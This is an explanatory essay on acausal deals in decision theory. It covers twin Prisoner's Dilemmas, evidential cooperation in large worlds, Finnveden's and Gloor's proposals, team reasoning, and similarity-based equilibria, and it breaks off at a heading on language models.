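# Whom an Acausal Deal Should Cover: One Counterpart, Every Similar Agent, or Only the Favourable Types

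## Deals between agents who cannot meet or communicate

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. When a choice involves other people, the usual advice assumes that the parties can bargain, sign a contract, check that the other side delivers, and retaliate if it does not. An acausal deal is an arrangement in which each agent benefits the other because its own choice is evidence about the other's choice, or is logically tied to it, even though neither can send the other a message or influence what the other does. The agent on the other side of the deal is called the counterpart.

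The reasoning behind acausal deals comes from a few simple games, where it is easiest to follow because the other players are clearly specified. Outside these games, an agent usually has only a rough description of its counterpart and has to work out whom the deal should cover.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, with a stranger and with a copy

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, once and in isolation, whether to cooperate or to defect. The cognitive scientist Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, used these payoffs:

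| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| A player who cooperates gets | $3 | $0 |
| A player who defects gets | $5 | $1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting pays $5 and cooperating pays $3. If the other player defects, defecting pays $1 and cooperating pays nothing. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it pays more whatever the other player does. A player needs to know only her own payoffs to see this. Both players can reason this way, so both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating. With different sums, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as each player gets the most from defecting alone, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least from cooperating alone.

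Ordinary exchange has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) shows. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each can keep their cap or hand it over. Whatever Rose does, Bill is better off keeping his, and the same goes for Rose, yet both would rather swap than keep what they have. People often solve this problem with contracts and reputations. Two agents who can never interact have neither, so in a trade each faces the one-shot dilemma.

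*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version in which the stranger is replaced by an exact copy of the agent, her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Each knows that the other reasons in the same way from the same considerations.

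What the agent should do depends on the decision theory she follows. Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best effects. The agent cannot affect her twin, so she treats the twin's choice as settled, with some probability *q* of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so she defects, and so does the twin. Under evidential decision theory, one should choose the act one would be most pleased to learn one had chosen, so the agent treats her own act as evidence about the twin's. If she thinks the twin is 99% likely to match her, cooperating is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while defecting is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she cooperates. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares put forward, a decision is the output of a mathematical function, and one should pick the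 output with the best results wherever something computes that function. The twin computes it too, so the agent considers only the cases where both cooperate or both defect, and she also cooperates.

Followers of evidential and functional decision theory agree about the twin for different reasons, and they disagree about some other cases. Suppose that a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an evidential reasoner would refuse to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, and that a functional reasoner would smoke, because the lesion does not compute her decision. Some defenders of evidential decision theory deny that it recommends refusing. In an acausal deal, an evidential reasoner can use any dependable connection between the two agents' choices, while a functional reasoner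 looks for a shared computation.

This notion of a shared computation is still rather loose. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises functional decision theory as "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave." In the paper's formal model, the twin's policy is a logical consequence of the agent's own, and making this precise would take something like a formal theory of logical causality. An exact copy poses little difficulty, but it is much less clear what a functional reasoner should conclude about an agent only roughly like her.

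The argument for cooperating with a copy has not won general acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2025, still describes committed supporters on each side. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2014 survey, about 30% of professional philosophers took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a reliable predictor with the same structure as the game between twins, and about 20% took the other side. A follower of causal decision theory can still cooperate with her copies if she binds herself to do so before they are made, because her commitment will then cause every later copy to cooperate. This does not work with agents who already exist elsewhere, so the case for acausal deals with them depends on rejecting causal decision theory, at least in its standard form.

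### Twenty players and a donation

The stakes of the argument change with more players, because one player's choice can be evidence about many others' choices. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts one of Hofstadter's games to this case. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply "C" or "D" without consulting anyone. Replying C gives each of the other 19 players $2, while replying D gives the sender $5. Each player cares only about her own bank balance.

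If everyone cooperates, each player receives 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone defects, each receives $5. A lone defector among 19 cooperators gets $38 + $5 = $43, and a lone cooperator among 19 defectors gets nothing. Defection dominates here as well, because when *k* of the others cooperate, a player gets 2*k* dollars by cooperating and 2*k* + 5 by defecting.

But suppose the other 19 are exact copies of the player, deciding in exactly the same circumstances. No copy can choose differently from the rest, so the $43 and $0 outcomes are impossible, and the player chooses between $38 and $5. Oesterheld then allows small differences between the players, such as a forgotten childhood memory, more skill at basketball, or a letter in a different typeface. These differences don't affect how the players think about the game, so their choices will still very probably match.

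Hofstadter calls cooperation on these grounds superrationality. The two arguments for it differ in what the players have to know about one another.

Hofstadter's argument is about players chosen for being rational. Two schoolchildren at opposite ends of a country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If the game likewise has one rational answer, every rational player will find it, so each need only ask whether she would prefer everyone to cooperate or everyone to defect. Each player must also expect the others to be rational, expect them to expect the same of everyone else, and so on.

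In 1983 Hofstadter tested this on twenty friends. Each made one choice, which counted against all 19 others. At the payoffs in the table above, universal cooperation would have paid $57 each and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. Hofstadter complained that even the cooperators had the wrong reasons. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. The most instructive reply came from Scott Buresh, who assumed that the others had reasoned as he had. He noticed that he felt drawn to cooperate about a third of the time and inferred that six or seven people would cooperate. He then took that number as fixed and defected as his best reply, without treating his own decision as evidence of what the others would decide.

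The result from Hofstadter's twenty friends counts against relying on his argument among people who are merely clever, though it cannot show whether the argument is valid. His letter had described the friends only as clever, and he later wished he had stressed their rationality. A player who expects everyone to find the one rational answer has to be right both that there is one and that the others will recognise it.

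Oesterheld mostly argues from similarity instead. In this version, the game master tells the players that they think alike about strange decision problems, but not whether they think well. The argument doesn't require the game to have a uniquely correct solution. If a player concludes that she should cooperate, others who reason much as she does will probably conclude the same, even if their reasoning is flawed. Oesterheld considers this argument more rigorous, and it is easier to apply when no authority can vouch for everyone's rationality. It also covers a different set of people, since it includes someone who shares the player's mistakes but may exclude someone who reasons impeccably in a very different way.

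Similarity of this kind comes in degrees, so it needs a measure. The correlation between an agent and another, written *c*, is how much more probable the agent thinks it is that the other cooperates if she cooperates herself:

*c* = P(the other cooperates | she cooperates) − P(the other cooperates | she defects)

The value of *c* is 1 for an exact copy of the player and 0 for someone about whom her choice tells her nothing. Suppose she believes that each of the other 19 players is 80% likely to do whatever she does. Each then has a 0.8 probability of cooperating if she cooperates and 0.2 if she defects, so *c*, the difference between these probabilities, is 0.6. She expects 19 × 0.8 × $2 = $30.40 if she cooperates and 19 × 0.2 × $2 + $5 = $12.60 if she defects. She therefore does better to cooperate, although she is far from certain what any other player will do. With a low enough correlation,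 she would do better to defect and take the $5.

The value of *c* depends on what the agent already knows. In another of Oesterheld's variations, a postal worker who predicts replies almost perfectly tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so *c* drops to about zero and she does better to take the $5. (Oesterheld adds that a player who had committed herself before hearing the prediction would still have had reason to cooperate.) So this reasoning is strongest where an agent cannot find out what the others are doing, and there she is also unlikely to know who they are.

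### Who fits the description

Oesterheld applies superrationality to distant agents because people on Earth usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. If the universe is vast or infinite, it probably contains many agents who think about these problems as some humans do, in regions that no signal from Earth will reach. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld originally called multiverse-wide superrationality, is the proposal to benefit the values of such agents because doing so is evidence that they benefit one's own. ECL works only if the agents care about what happens in distant regions, since otherwise nothing anyone does there could benefit them. The donation game takes this concern for granted.

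ECL is one kind of acausal deal. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) distinguishes it from acausal trade, a term he reserves for agents who reach an agreement by simulating each other. An agent engaged in ECL does not simulate any particular agent. She relies on her own reasoning and her belief that others reason similarly.

An agent can believe that others reason as she does without knowing what they value or what they can do for her. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering is left. She can either increase her own utility by 1 or do 100 units of good for agents elsewhere who value other things, such as art or science. She knows only that those agents reason as she does. That description fits an art lover whose world is full of interesting things but also full of misery, which she could relieve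 while giving up little herself. It also fits an art lover in a poor and backward civilization who can do almost nothing for anyone, another reducer of suffering who would work for the same goal without any deal, and even a sadist. Oesterheld describes a donation game among twenty pure sadists in which the prizes are hours of torture, and if they think sufficiently alike, cooperating is the right choice by their own lights. Decision theories, as philosophers currently discuss them, are about how to pursue goals and leave the goals themselves open.

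These four agents are of different types, where a type is fixed by an agent's values, abilities, beliefs and way of deciding. Treutlein, who models ECL as a bargaining problem, uses the word for an agent's values and empirical situation, and he gives every player probabilities over the types that any other player might have. The reducer of suffering likewise can't look up her counterpart. At best she can estimate how probable it is that an agent who reasons as she does loves art, lacks power or enjoys cruelty, and agents of all these types may be asking the same about her.

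There are three candidate answers to the question of whom her deal should cover:

- One identified partner. She settles on a single counterpart whose values and abilities she can specify, for instance the lover of art in the miserable world, and makes the deal with that agent alone.
- Every sufficiently similar agent. Resemblance in reasoning decides who is in, so the deal takes in the powerless art lover and the sadist along with the rest. Oesterheld's position is close to this one: he would leave out agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all, and he thinks any narrower limit risky.
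- Favourable types only. She sorts the agents who fit her description and includes just those types whose inclusion raises her own expected utility. The art lover who can relieve suffering is an obvious candidate, and the sadist an obvious one to drop.

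## Stating whom the decision covers

The reducer of suffering might like to deal only with the capable art lover. She could help art lovers alone, but she can't choose whom her decision is evidence about. That depends on how she decided, because anyone who decides in the same way is likely to reach the same decision.

### A choice as a rule over types

Oesterheld separates giving from receiving in a game called the donation circle. Six players stand in a circle, and each can either give the next player $5 or keep $2 for herself. A player can receive a gift only from the player behind her, whom she can't benefit. Suppose her cooperation makes that player's cooperation more probable by *c*. Cooperating then gains her an expected *c* × $5 and costs her $2, so she should cooperate if *c* is above 0.4.

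Which agents a choice is evidence about depends on the reasons for the choice. As Oesterheld puts it, acting only for some reason X reveals nothing about agents who don't know or care about X. Someone who cooperates because of superrationality learns nothing about 19 players who make fun of it, but she learns a little about every agent who might act for the same reason, whatever that agent values.

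These agents will often do different things for the same reason. A reducer of suffering who decides to help other values cheaply might create some art, while an art lover who decides the same thing might relieve some misery. So a decision made without contact acts as a rule that assigns an action to each type, and an agent has to evaluate the rule as a whole. Its value to her is

*V* = Σ (*n* × *c* × *g*) − *L*

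The sum runs over all types. For each type, *n* is the number of other agents of that type, *c* is her correlation with each of them, and *g* is what each would add to her values by following the rule. *L* is what following it costs her directly. Suppose that the reducer of suffering gives up one unit of her own goal to follow the rule, and that she believes the following:

| Type | Number (*n*) | Correlation (*c*) | Each one's contribution (*g*) | Product |
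|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art lovers who can relieve suffering | 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 500 |
| Art lovers who can't help anyone | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Able art lovers who reject superrationality | 50,000 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Other reducers of suffering | 500 | 0.2 | −1 | −100 |

The products add up to 400, so the rule is worth 399 after subtracting the 1 she gives up. The other reducers of suffering reduce its value because they too will spend less on the goal they share with her. The art lovers who reject superrationality don't affect its value, even though there are many of them. Oesterheld is willing to suppose that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us. If a billion others remain and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we should still expect 10 million more cooperators.

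The formula assumes that contributions add up. This is reasonable for someone who wants as little suffering as possible, since agents in distant regions can't interfere with each other. But it would be wrong for someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere, because a second proof is worth nothing to her.

An agent can still make a deal with one identified agent in some circumstances. In the twin's game, only one other person can affect the agent's payoff, so the sum has a single term. An agent could also make a deal with one counterpart among many if she could model that counterpart in enough detail to see whether the counterpart's help depends on her own. She could then make her help conditional on the answer. Treutlein's acausal traders, who simulate each other, can do this. The model has to show that the counterpart's choice responds to hers, perhaps because the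 counterpart is modelling her as well. If it only predicted the choice, she would be like the player given the postal worker's prediction in the donation game, who knows what the other will do and has no reason to cooperate. The reducer of suffering has no such model of an art lover in a region she will never observe.

### The problem of description

To apply the rule, an agent must be able to describe her decision in terms that also fit agents in other situations. This is often easy. Oesterheld imagines seeing Anna use her left arm to bandage her injured right arm. A few days later, Bob hurts his left arm. We expect him to bandage his left arm, rather than his right arm or Anna's, because we describe what Anna did as bandaging one's own injured arm to stop the bleeding.

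The right description is harder to find in an acausal deal. When the reducer of suffering spends some of her resources on art, we can describe what she does in three ways.

The meaning of "cooperate" is clear enough among the twenty players of the donation game, who all choose between the same two replies, but much less clear when players' situations differ. In another of Oesterheld's games, three players whose decisions correlate strongly can send each other cake. The first player has one strawberry and one vanilla cake and likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second has three vanilla cakes and likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both equally. They could all gain if the first ended up with one strawberry and two vanilla, the second with one strawberry, and the third with two vanilla. But infinitely many other divisions would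 also leave everyone better off. If the first player sends the second some strawberry cake, she has no obvious way to tell how much vanilla to expect back, even if the two of them think exactly alike.

*She helps other values when it requires little sacrifice.* This covers agents in very different circumstances, as long as they have some way to help with little sacrifice. It does not require anything of an agent who could help only at a large sacrifice, even if his help would benefit others far more than it would set him back. It also leaves open what counts as little sacrifice.

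*She follows a fair bargaining procedure.* This description now covers agents who can help only by giving up a lot, because a procedure can require them to help when the benefit is large enough. But it leaves out agents who help others by habit and have never thought about bargaining. Agents who mean different things by "fair" may also fall into separate classes.

All three descriptions may be true of the same act. The reducer of suffering can't just pick the description that covers the most agents, because the evidence her act provides depends on the reasons that moved her. If she helps because helping requires little of her, calling it a fair bargain doesn't make her act evidence about bargainers.

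Oesterheld compares the problem to one in Kant's ethics. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on a maxim that they could will everyone to follow, but it is notoriously hard to say which maxim a given act expresses. Oesterheld thinks that although an act may have no single correct maxim, there probably is a correct answer to how two agents' decisions correlate. That answer would follow from a full theory of how agents should make decisions and form beliefs about a world that includes themselves. Nobody has such a theory, so for now people have to rely on judgement.

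### Finnveden's procedure

An agent can try to get around the problem by choosing at a more abstract level. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, counts "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as an action in its own right. Two agents whose options have nothing in common can still both take that action. The algorithm he proposes tells an agent to consider everyone else who is trying to decide what to do, and to look for a joint policy that recommends an action to each of them. She looks for the policy as follows:

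1. She checks that the policy is good for her. Her values must do better, in expectation, than if she simply pursued them. Any improvement has to come from other agents doing their part, so she estimates how much more likely they are to follow a similar algorithm if she follows this one.
2. She checks that the policy is good for every other participant, as that participant sees it. For this she needs to estimate how much influence the others believe they have over her and over one another. Their beliefs may differ from hers, because they have different information.
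3. She prefers a policy on which the participants can converge without talking. It should divide the gains fairly and leave no way to make someone better off at nobody's expense, given what the participants believe. It should also either stand out as the natural choice or still work if other agents' rough calculations lead them to a slightly different policy.

Finnveden illustrates this with two players, Alice and Bob, who each think that following the algorithm makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If each can pay $1 to give the other $3, the policy is for both to pay. Each then expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

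The algorithm matters more when the players have different options. Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any amount *x* to Alice. Alice expects 0.5*x* − 1, so she gains only if *x* is above $2. Bob expects 0.5 × 5 − *x*, so he gains only if *x* is below $2.50. Any amount between the two passes the first two checks. Finnveden suggests $2.33 because equal gains seem the most natural place to settle, and at that amount each expects to gain about $0.17. Alice's decision to follow the algorithm is evidence that Bob follows it too, although it assigns them different actions. Finnveden then gives a formula for when two large groups of agents can make a deal.

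He argues that we should expect the algorithm to cover a wide class of agents. An agent who follows it departs from pursuing her own values only when she expects to gain by doing so. If she thinks her choice has no bearing on anyone else's, she carries on as before. This argument doesn't depend on her particular situation, so it should appeal to other agents for the same reason it appeals to her. It is a good argument that many agents have reason to follow the algorithm, but a weaker one that many of them do, and the correlation depends on how likely they are to follow it.

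Finnveden acknowledges that the case for the algorithm is clearest when everyone knows what everyone else believes. He is unsure whether it holds when agents are guessing wildly about each other's beliefs, and about beliefs about beliefs. Nobody could carry out the ideal procedure, so everyone would use an approximation. He doesn't know which approximations are good enough, or whether a crude attempt made in good faith is evidence that more capable agents use a far more advanced version. Those agents might also change the algorithm a great deal after thinking about it.

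The algorithm's most serious flaw is that it compares following the policy only with pursuing one's own values, when agents could also look for another form of cooperation that benefits them more. Finnveden describes a game in which two of three players would rather deal with each other and leave out the third, and he doesn't know how to write a general algorithm that handles it. So an agent can use his procedure to decide what to do once she knows who is taking part, but it doesn't fully determine who that is.

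### Gloor's heuristics

In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Lukas Gloor agrees that a lot depends on how abstractly agents describe their decision, but he looks for an approach that people could actually use. In his ideal, all superrational cooperators maximise one compromise between their values. He thinks consulting this compromise for every decision would be far too laborious and error-prone, so he recommends "cooperation heuristics" that roughly approximate it. One example is to benefit other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid hurting them when there is little to gain.

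This heuristic is easy to follow and hard to get badly wrong, but it is vague, and Gloor says the gains would be far from the maximum even if everyone followed it. Finnveden accepts that it is fairly clear what other agents would be doing if they followed such heuristics. Few agents could carry out his more abstract algorithm, but he suspects it would support cooperation between agents in more unequal situations, and he hopes it would determine more precisely how much each should give.

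Gloor lists many ways in which potential cooperators differ, including their expertise and how common, well known and easy to benefit their values are. He thinks these differences make cooperation messy but not impossible, because agents can select heuristics in the same way and still act very differently. For example, people on Earth could decide to cooperate mainly with the values they know best. A civilization with values completely alien to ours would follow the same heuristic and cooperate mainly with the values it knows best. Neither would do much for the other directly, but both would be good at helping the values they had chosen.

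Gloor denies that a more inclusive heuristic is always better, because nobody who joins the deal gives it their whole attention and each further value system takes up some of everyone's time. It takes much less effort to work out where one can do the most good among three value systems than among three hundred. An agent with unlimited computing power could include everyone. For humans, Gloor suggests considering only value systems observed on Earth, and weighting them by how many influential supporters are seriously interested in this kind of cooperation. He would then adjust the weights for accidents of history and occasionally choose a less familiar value system at random to study. He calls all this highly speculative and isn't convinced that it should change what anyone does.

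### Whoever else is cooperating

Philosophers asked who belongs to the cooperating group well before anyone proposed ECL. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) tried to reconcile the utilitarian idea that each individual should do what has the best consequences in her circumstances with the idea that any group should do the same in its own. He wanted a theory that was "adaptable". As the blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) explains, a theory is adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, are guaranteed to produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. A theory that tells each person to do what would be best if everyone did it fails this test, because a lone follower may do her part in a plan that nobody else is carrying out.

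In Regan's view, each agent should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. The agent first holds herself ready to take part in a joint effort. She then identifies the other agents who are willing, who understand the situation, and who can also correctly identify the willing agents. Next, she finds out how everyone else is behaving, works out the best plan for her group given that behaviour, and does her part. If she finds nobody to cooperate with, she does whatever is best on her own, which Regan describes as "co-operating with the empty class".

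The definition looks circular, because whether one agent belongs to the group depends on whether the others do. Each must also be right about what the others believe about her, and so on without end. Regan replies that cooperators can meet this requirement without holding infinitely many beliefs. They need to understand the situation, know that the others are well motivated and understand it too, and have no false beliefs about what the others believe beyond that.

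Agents can still misjudge who is a cooperator, as Regan shows with two agents, Whiff and Poof, who can each push a button. If both push, they produce 10 units of good. If neither pushes, they produce 6, and if only one pushes, they produce none. If each believes that the other is not a cooperator, neither pushes. Each has then done the best thing given what the other did, but they get 6 when they could have had 10. If Whiff wrongly counts Poof as a cooperator and pushes alone, they get nothing.

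Regan's definition excludes uncooperative agents without needing a list of approved values. But he has in mind agents who share a goal, whereas the reducer of suffering and the art lover want different things. He allows, though, that two prisoners who escape their dilemma might count as cooperating. His agents also have to find out who is willing to cooperate and what everyone else is doing. Agents without contact can't do this, so they need a version of the definition that uses probabilities.

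### Belonging to the team with some probability

Bacharach (1999) supplies a way to state whom a decision covers in his work on team reasoning. By the definition Butterfill quotes in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, someone reasons as a member of a team if she works out the best feasible combination of actions for all its members and then does her part. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, count Regan among those who proposed the idea. They describe a team reasoner as asking "What should we do?", whereas each player in ordinary game theory asks "What should I do?" In their simplest version, the members all know that everyone in the group identifies with it. Bacharach drops this requirement, so a player may be reasoning for a team or only for herself, and the others know only how probable each is.

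Pacuit and Roy (2010), in *Logic, Interaction and Collective Agency*, set out the formal model. A player's type is the team for which she acts, and a team can consist of one person. All players start with the same probabilities for who has which type. Each team has a protocol, which tells every member what to do if she turns out to be acting for that team. A protocol is therefore also a rule that assigns actions to types. Whoever chooses it knows that some of the people it was written for may not follow it.

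Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperation pays 2.5 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player independently belongs to the two-person team with probability *w*, and anyone who doesn't belong defects. The team wants the average of the two players' payoffs to be as high as possible. If its protocol is to defect, the average is always 2. If its protocol is to cooperate, there are three possibilities:

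- Both players belong, with probability *w*². Both cooperate, and the average is 2.5.
- Exactly one belongs, with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*). One gets 0 and the other gets 3, so the average is 1.5.
- Neither belongs, with probability (1 − *w*)². Both defect, and the average is 2.

The expected average is 2.5*w*² + 3*w*(1 − *w*) + 2(1 − *w*)², which simplifies to 2 − *w* + 1.5*w*². If nobody tries to cooperate, the average is 2. The expected average is higher than that only if *w* exceeds 2/3, so team members should cooperate only in that case. Cooperation gives an average of 2.16 at *w* = 0.8, but only 1.875 at *w* = 0.5.

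Two-thirds is a high threshold. Gold and Sugden report that between 40 and 50 per cent of people typically cooperate in anonymous, one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas played for money. Those experiments didn't all use these payoffs, and people cooperate for many reasons. But even if every cooperator were a team reasoner, they would be too few to justify cooperating in this game.

The threshold is higher still for an agent who already knows that she belongs and cares only about her own payoff, as the parties to an acausal deal do. If she cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability *w*, so she expects 2.5*w*. If she defects, any fellow member defects too, and she gets 2. She should therefore cooperate only if *w* is above 0.8. The team's threshold is lower because its calculation includes the chance that she is the outsider who takes 3 from a cooperator. When *w* is between 2/3 and 0.8,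 a player who doesn't yet know whether she belongs would want everyone to follow the cooperative protocol, but she would regret it after learning that she does. Deals among merely possible agents raise the same difficulty.

Bacharach's *w* plays the same role in this game as the correlation *c*, since a member's choice determines what other members do and has no bearing on outsiders. But *w* depends on team membership, and Butterfill also quotes Sugden's view that a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to belong to it. The correlation doesn't require this, because an agent who doesn't see herself as part of any team can still reason so much like another that each one's choice is evidence about the other's.

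### Choosing the description that suits oneself

An agent can go wrong by working out which description of her decision would benefit her most and then adopting it. In a blatant example from Oesterheld, Dennis, a player in the donation game, reasons that if he determines the rational policy, he should make it "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". If all twenty players followed that policy, he would get $43. But he chooses it because it favours him, and the same reasoning would lead another player, Dana, to make an exception for Dana. His choice is therefore evidence that every player will make an exception for herself, in which case they all defect and get $5 each.

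People are unlikely to put their own names into a rule, but they can tailor it to themselves without noticing. Gloor calls this "superrationalizing", meaning that the heuristic an agent thinks she is following differs from the one that actually guides her. He illustrates it with two invented value systems. Straightforwardists have priorities that most other cooperators share, so they do well when everyone thinks crudely and supports whatever is popular. They conclude that crude thinking is good enough. Complicatedists have unusual priorities and worry that others will overlook them, so they conclude that everyone should take great care over rare values. Each group expects the rest to adopt its heuristic, though its reasons for choosing it apply only to itself.

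The error can eliminate most of the gains from a deal. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob both gain if Bob transfers between $2 and $2.50. Suppose Alice works out this range and then finds a principle of fairness under which Bob should send $2.45. She would expect to gain 0.5 × $2.45 − $1 = $0.225. But if Bob thinks as she does, he will find a principle that suits him and send perhaps $2.05, and her expected gain falls to $0.025. Each could have expected about $0.17 from the equal split. If Bob favours himself a little more and sends less than $2, Alice would do better to make no deal.

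Oesterheld suggests asking, before any decision, whether superrationalists with other values would plausibly arrive at the same one. This would stop Dennis, but it helps less against a bias that the agent can't see in herself. She could instead commit to a description before working out how much she would gain from it. Gloor sees a difficulty with similar early commitments, because even people who have thought little about the matter probably have a rough idea of whether a commitment would benefit their own values. An agent who commits early because she has a good feeling about the outcome can't expect the same commitment from agents who don't share that feeling.

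## Judging how similar a counterpart must be

Once an agent has described her decision, she knows which other agents it might be evidence about, but not how strong that evidence is. The reducer of suffering may be right that an art lover could act for the same reason she does, but she may still see almost no connection between their choices. Whether the connection is strong enough to justify the deal depends on what she would give up and what she could gain.

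### The threshold changes with the deal

Suppose that cooperating costs an agent *L*, and that her counterpart's cooperation is worth *g* to her. If she cooperates, she expects *g* × P(the other cooperates | she cooperates) − *L*. If she defects, she expects *g* × P(the other cooperates | she defects). The difference between the two is *c* × *g* − *L*, so she should cooperate when

*c* × *g* > *L*, or equivalently *c* > *L*/*g*.

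If $1 buys the other player $3, the correlation has to exceed 1/3. In the donation game, 19 other players can each add $2 and cooperating costs $5, so she needs 38*c* > 5, which means a *c* above 5/38, or about 0.13. The same calculation gives very different answers for other games:

| Deal | Cost of cooperating | Gain if all the others cooperate | *c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin's game | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
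| Donation game with 20 players | $5 | $38 | 0.13 |
| $1 buys the other player $3 | $1 | $3 | 0.33 |
| Donation circle | $2 | $5 | 0.40 |
| Donation game with 4 players | $5 | $6 | 0.83 |

An agent whose correlation with her is 0.2 is similar enough for the first two deals but not for the other three. Which agents count as "sufficiently similar" therefore differs from deal to deal, so nobody can list the similar agents before identifying a deal.

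The threshold applies to the difference her choice makes to the others' chances of cooperating, which can be large enough even when she expects most of them to defect. Suppose each of the 19 others has a 20% chance of cooperating if she does and a 5% chance if she doesn't. She expects 19 × 0.2 × $2 = $7.60 from cooperating and 19 × 0.05 × $2 + $5 = $6.90 from defecting, so she should cooperate. If the two chances were 95% and 90%, she would expect nearly everyone to cooperate but should still defect, because she would expect $39.20 from defecting and $36.10 from cooperating.

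In the donation game, her correlations with the other players must add up to more than 2.5, but the players don't each have to pass the threshold. Three near-copies at 0.9 each are enough, even if the remaining 16 players' choices are uncorrelated with hers. Those 16 still get their $2, because a reply of C benefits everyone.

The formula is exact only when cooperating costs the same whatever the other player does. In Hofstadter's Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs $2 against a cooperator and $1 against a defector, so the threshold varies between 1/3 and 1/2, rising with the chance that the other player cooperates with a defector.

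### Players who can observe their similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when players can observe a measure of how similar they are. Two people each submit a policy to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Cooperating gives the other side *G*, and defecting gives one's own side 1. Before choosing, each policy receives a single number, the difference between the two policies plus random noise.

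Most of the analysis concerns threshold policies, which cooperate if the number is no higher than some value θ and defect otherwise. The difference between two policies is the gap between their thresholds. Suppose one player's threshold is 1/2 and the other's is 3/4, and the noise is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each policy receives 1/4 plus noise. The first cooperates if the noise is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4, and the second if it is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2.

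If both players choose a threshold of 1, their policies always cooperate. Suppose *G* is 3 and one player lowers her threshold to 0.9. The gap between the thresholds is now 0.1, so her policy cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, and the other player's only when it is at most 0.9. She saves 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 by defecting more often, but loses 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 because the other policy also defects more often. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only her own policy. When she cooperates less, the other player's cooperation falls by half as much, which works like a correlation of 0.5. Lowering her threshold doesn't benefit her as long as 0.5 × *G* is at least 1, so the first result in the paper requires *G* to be at least 2.

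This isn't yet an acausal deal, because changing one policy changes the number the other policy receives. A follower of causal decision theory would therefore also submit the cooperative policy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues chose this set-up partly to avoid the philosophical dispute about copies. Agents who will never receive a signal from each other can't rely on this set-up, but the model shows how much depends on the way similarity is measured.

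Even with a sensible measure of similarity, cooperation is only one possible result. Two policies that always defect are also in equilibrium, and so are two policies that share any threshold between 0 and 1. With a shared threshold of 0.5, they cooperate half the time. If the noise is normally distributed and *G* is 2, the policies can't cooperate more than half the time in any equilibrium.

With a suitably chosen measure, the players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what she could guarantee herself, including lopsided ones. When *G* is 2, for example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time. The measure that supports this outcome treats these two different policies as identical, and two copies of the first policy as different. A further theorem excludes such measures by assuming that copies always count as most similar,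 that the measure treats both players alike, and that a policy can look as different as possible while playing any strategy. Under these assumptions, the best equilibrium in symmetric games whose payoffs add up gives both players the same payoff, because a player who got less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

The researchers also had neural networks learn a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave each −5. Pairs of networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A policy of cooperating with similar opponents helps only against an opponent that already has such a policy, so neither network would gain by adopting it first. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against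 copies of itself and against random opponents. In 26 of these runs, the pair reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

The training helped. The networks cooperated almost fully by the end of it, but then unlearned some of that cooperation while adjusting to each other. They had also trained only against copies of themselves and random opponents. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues warn that this may not teach a network to recognise a competent opponent that won't cooperate, so it may cooperate with opponents too different from it.

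### Language models told how similar they are

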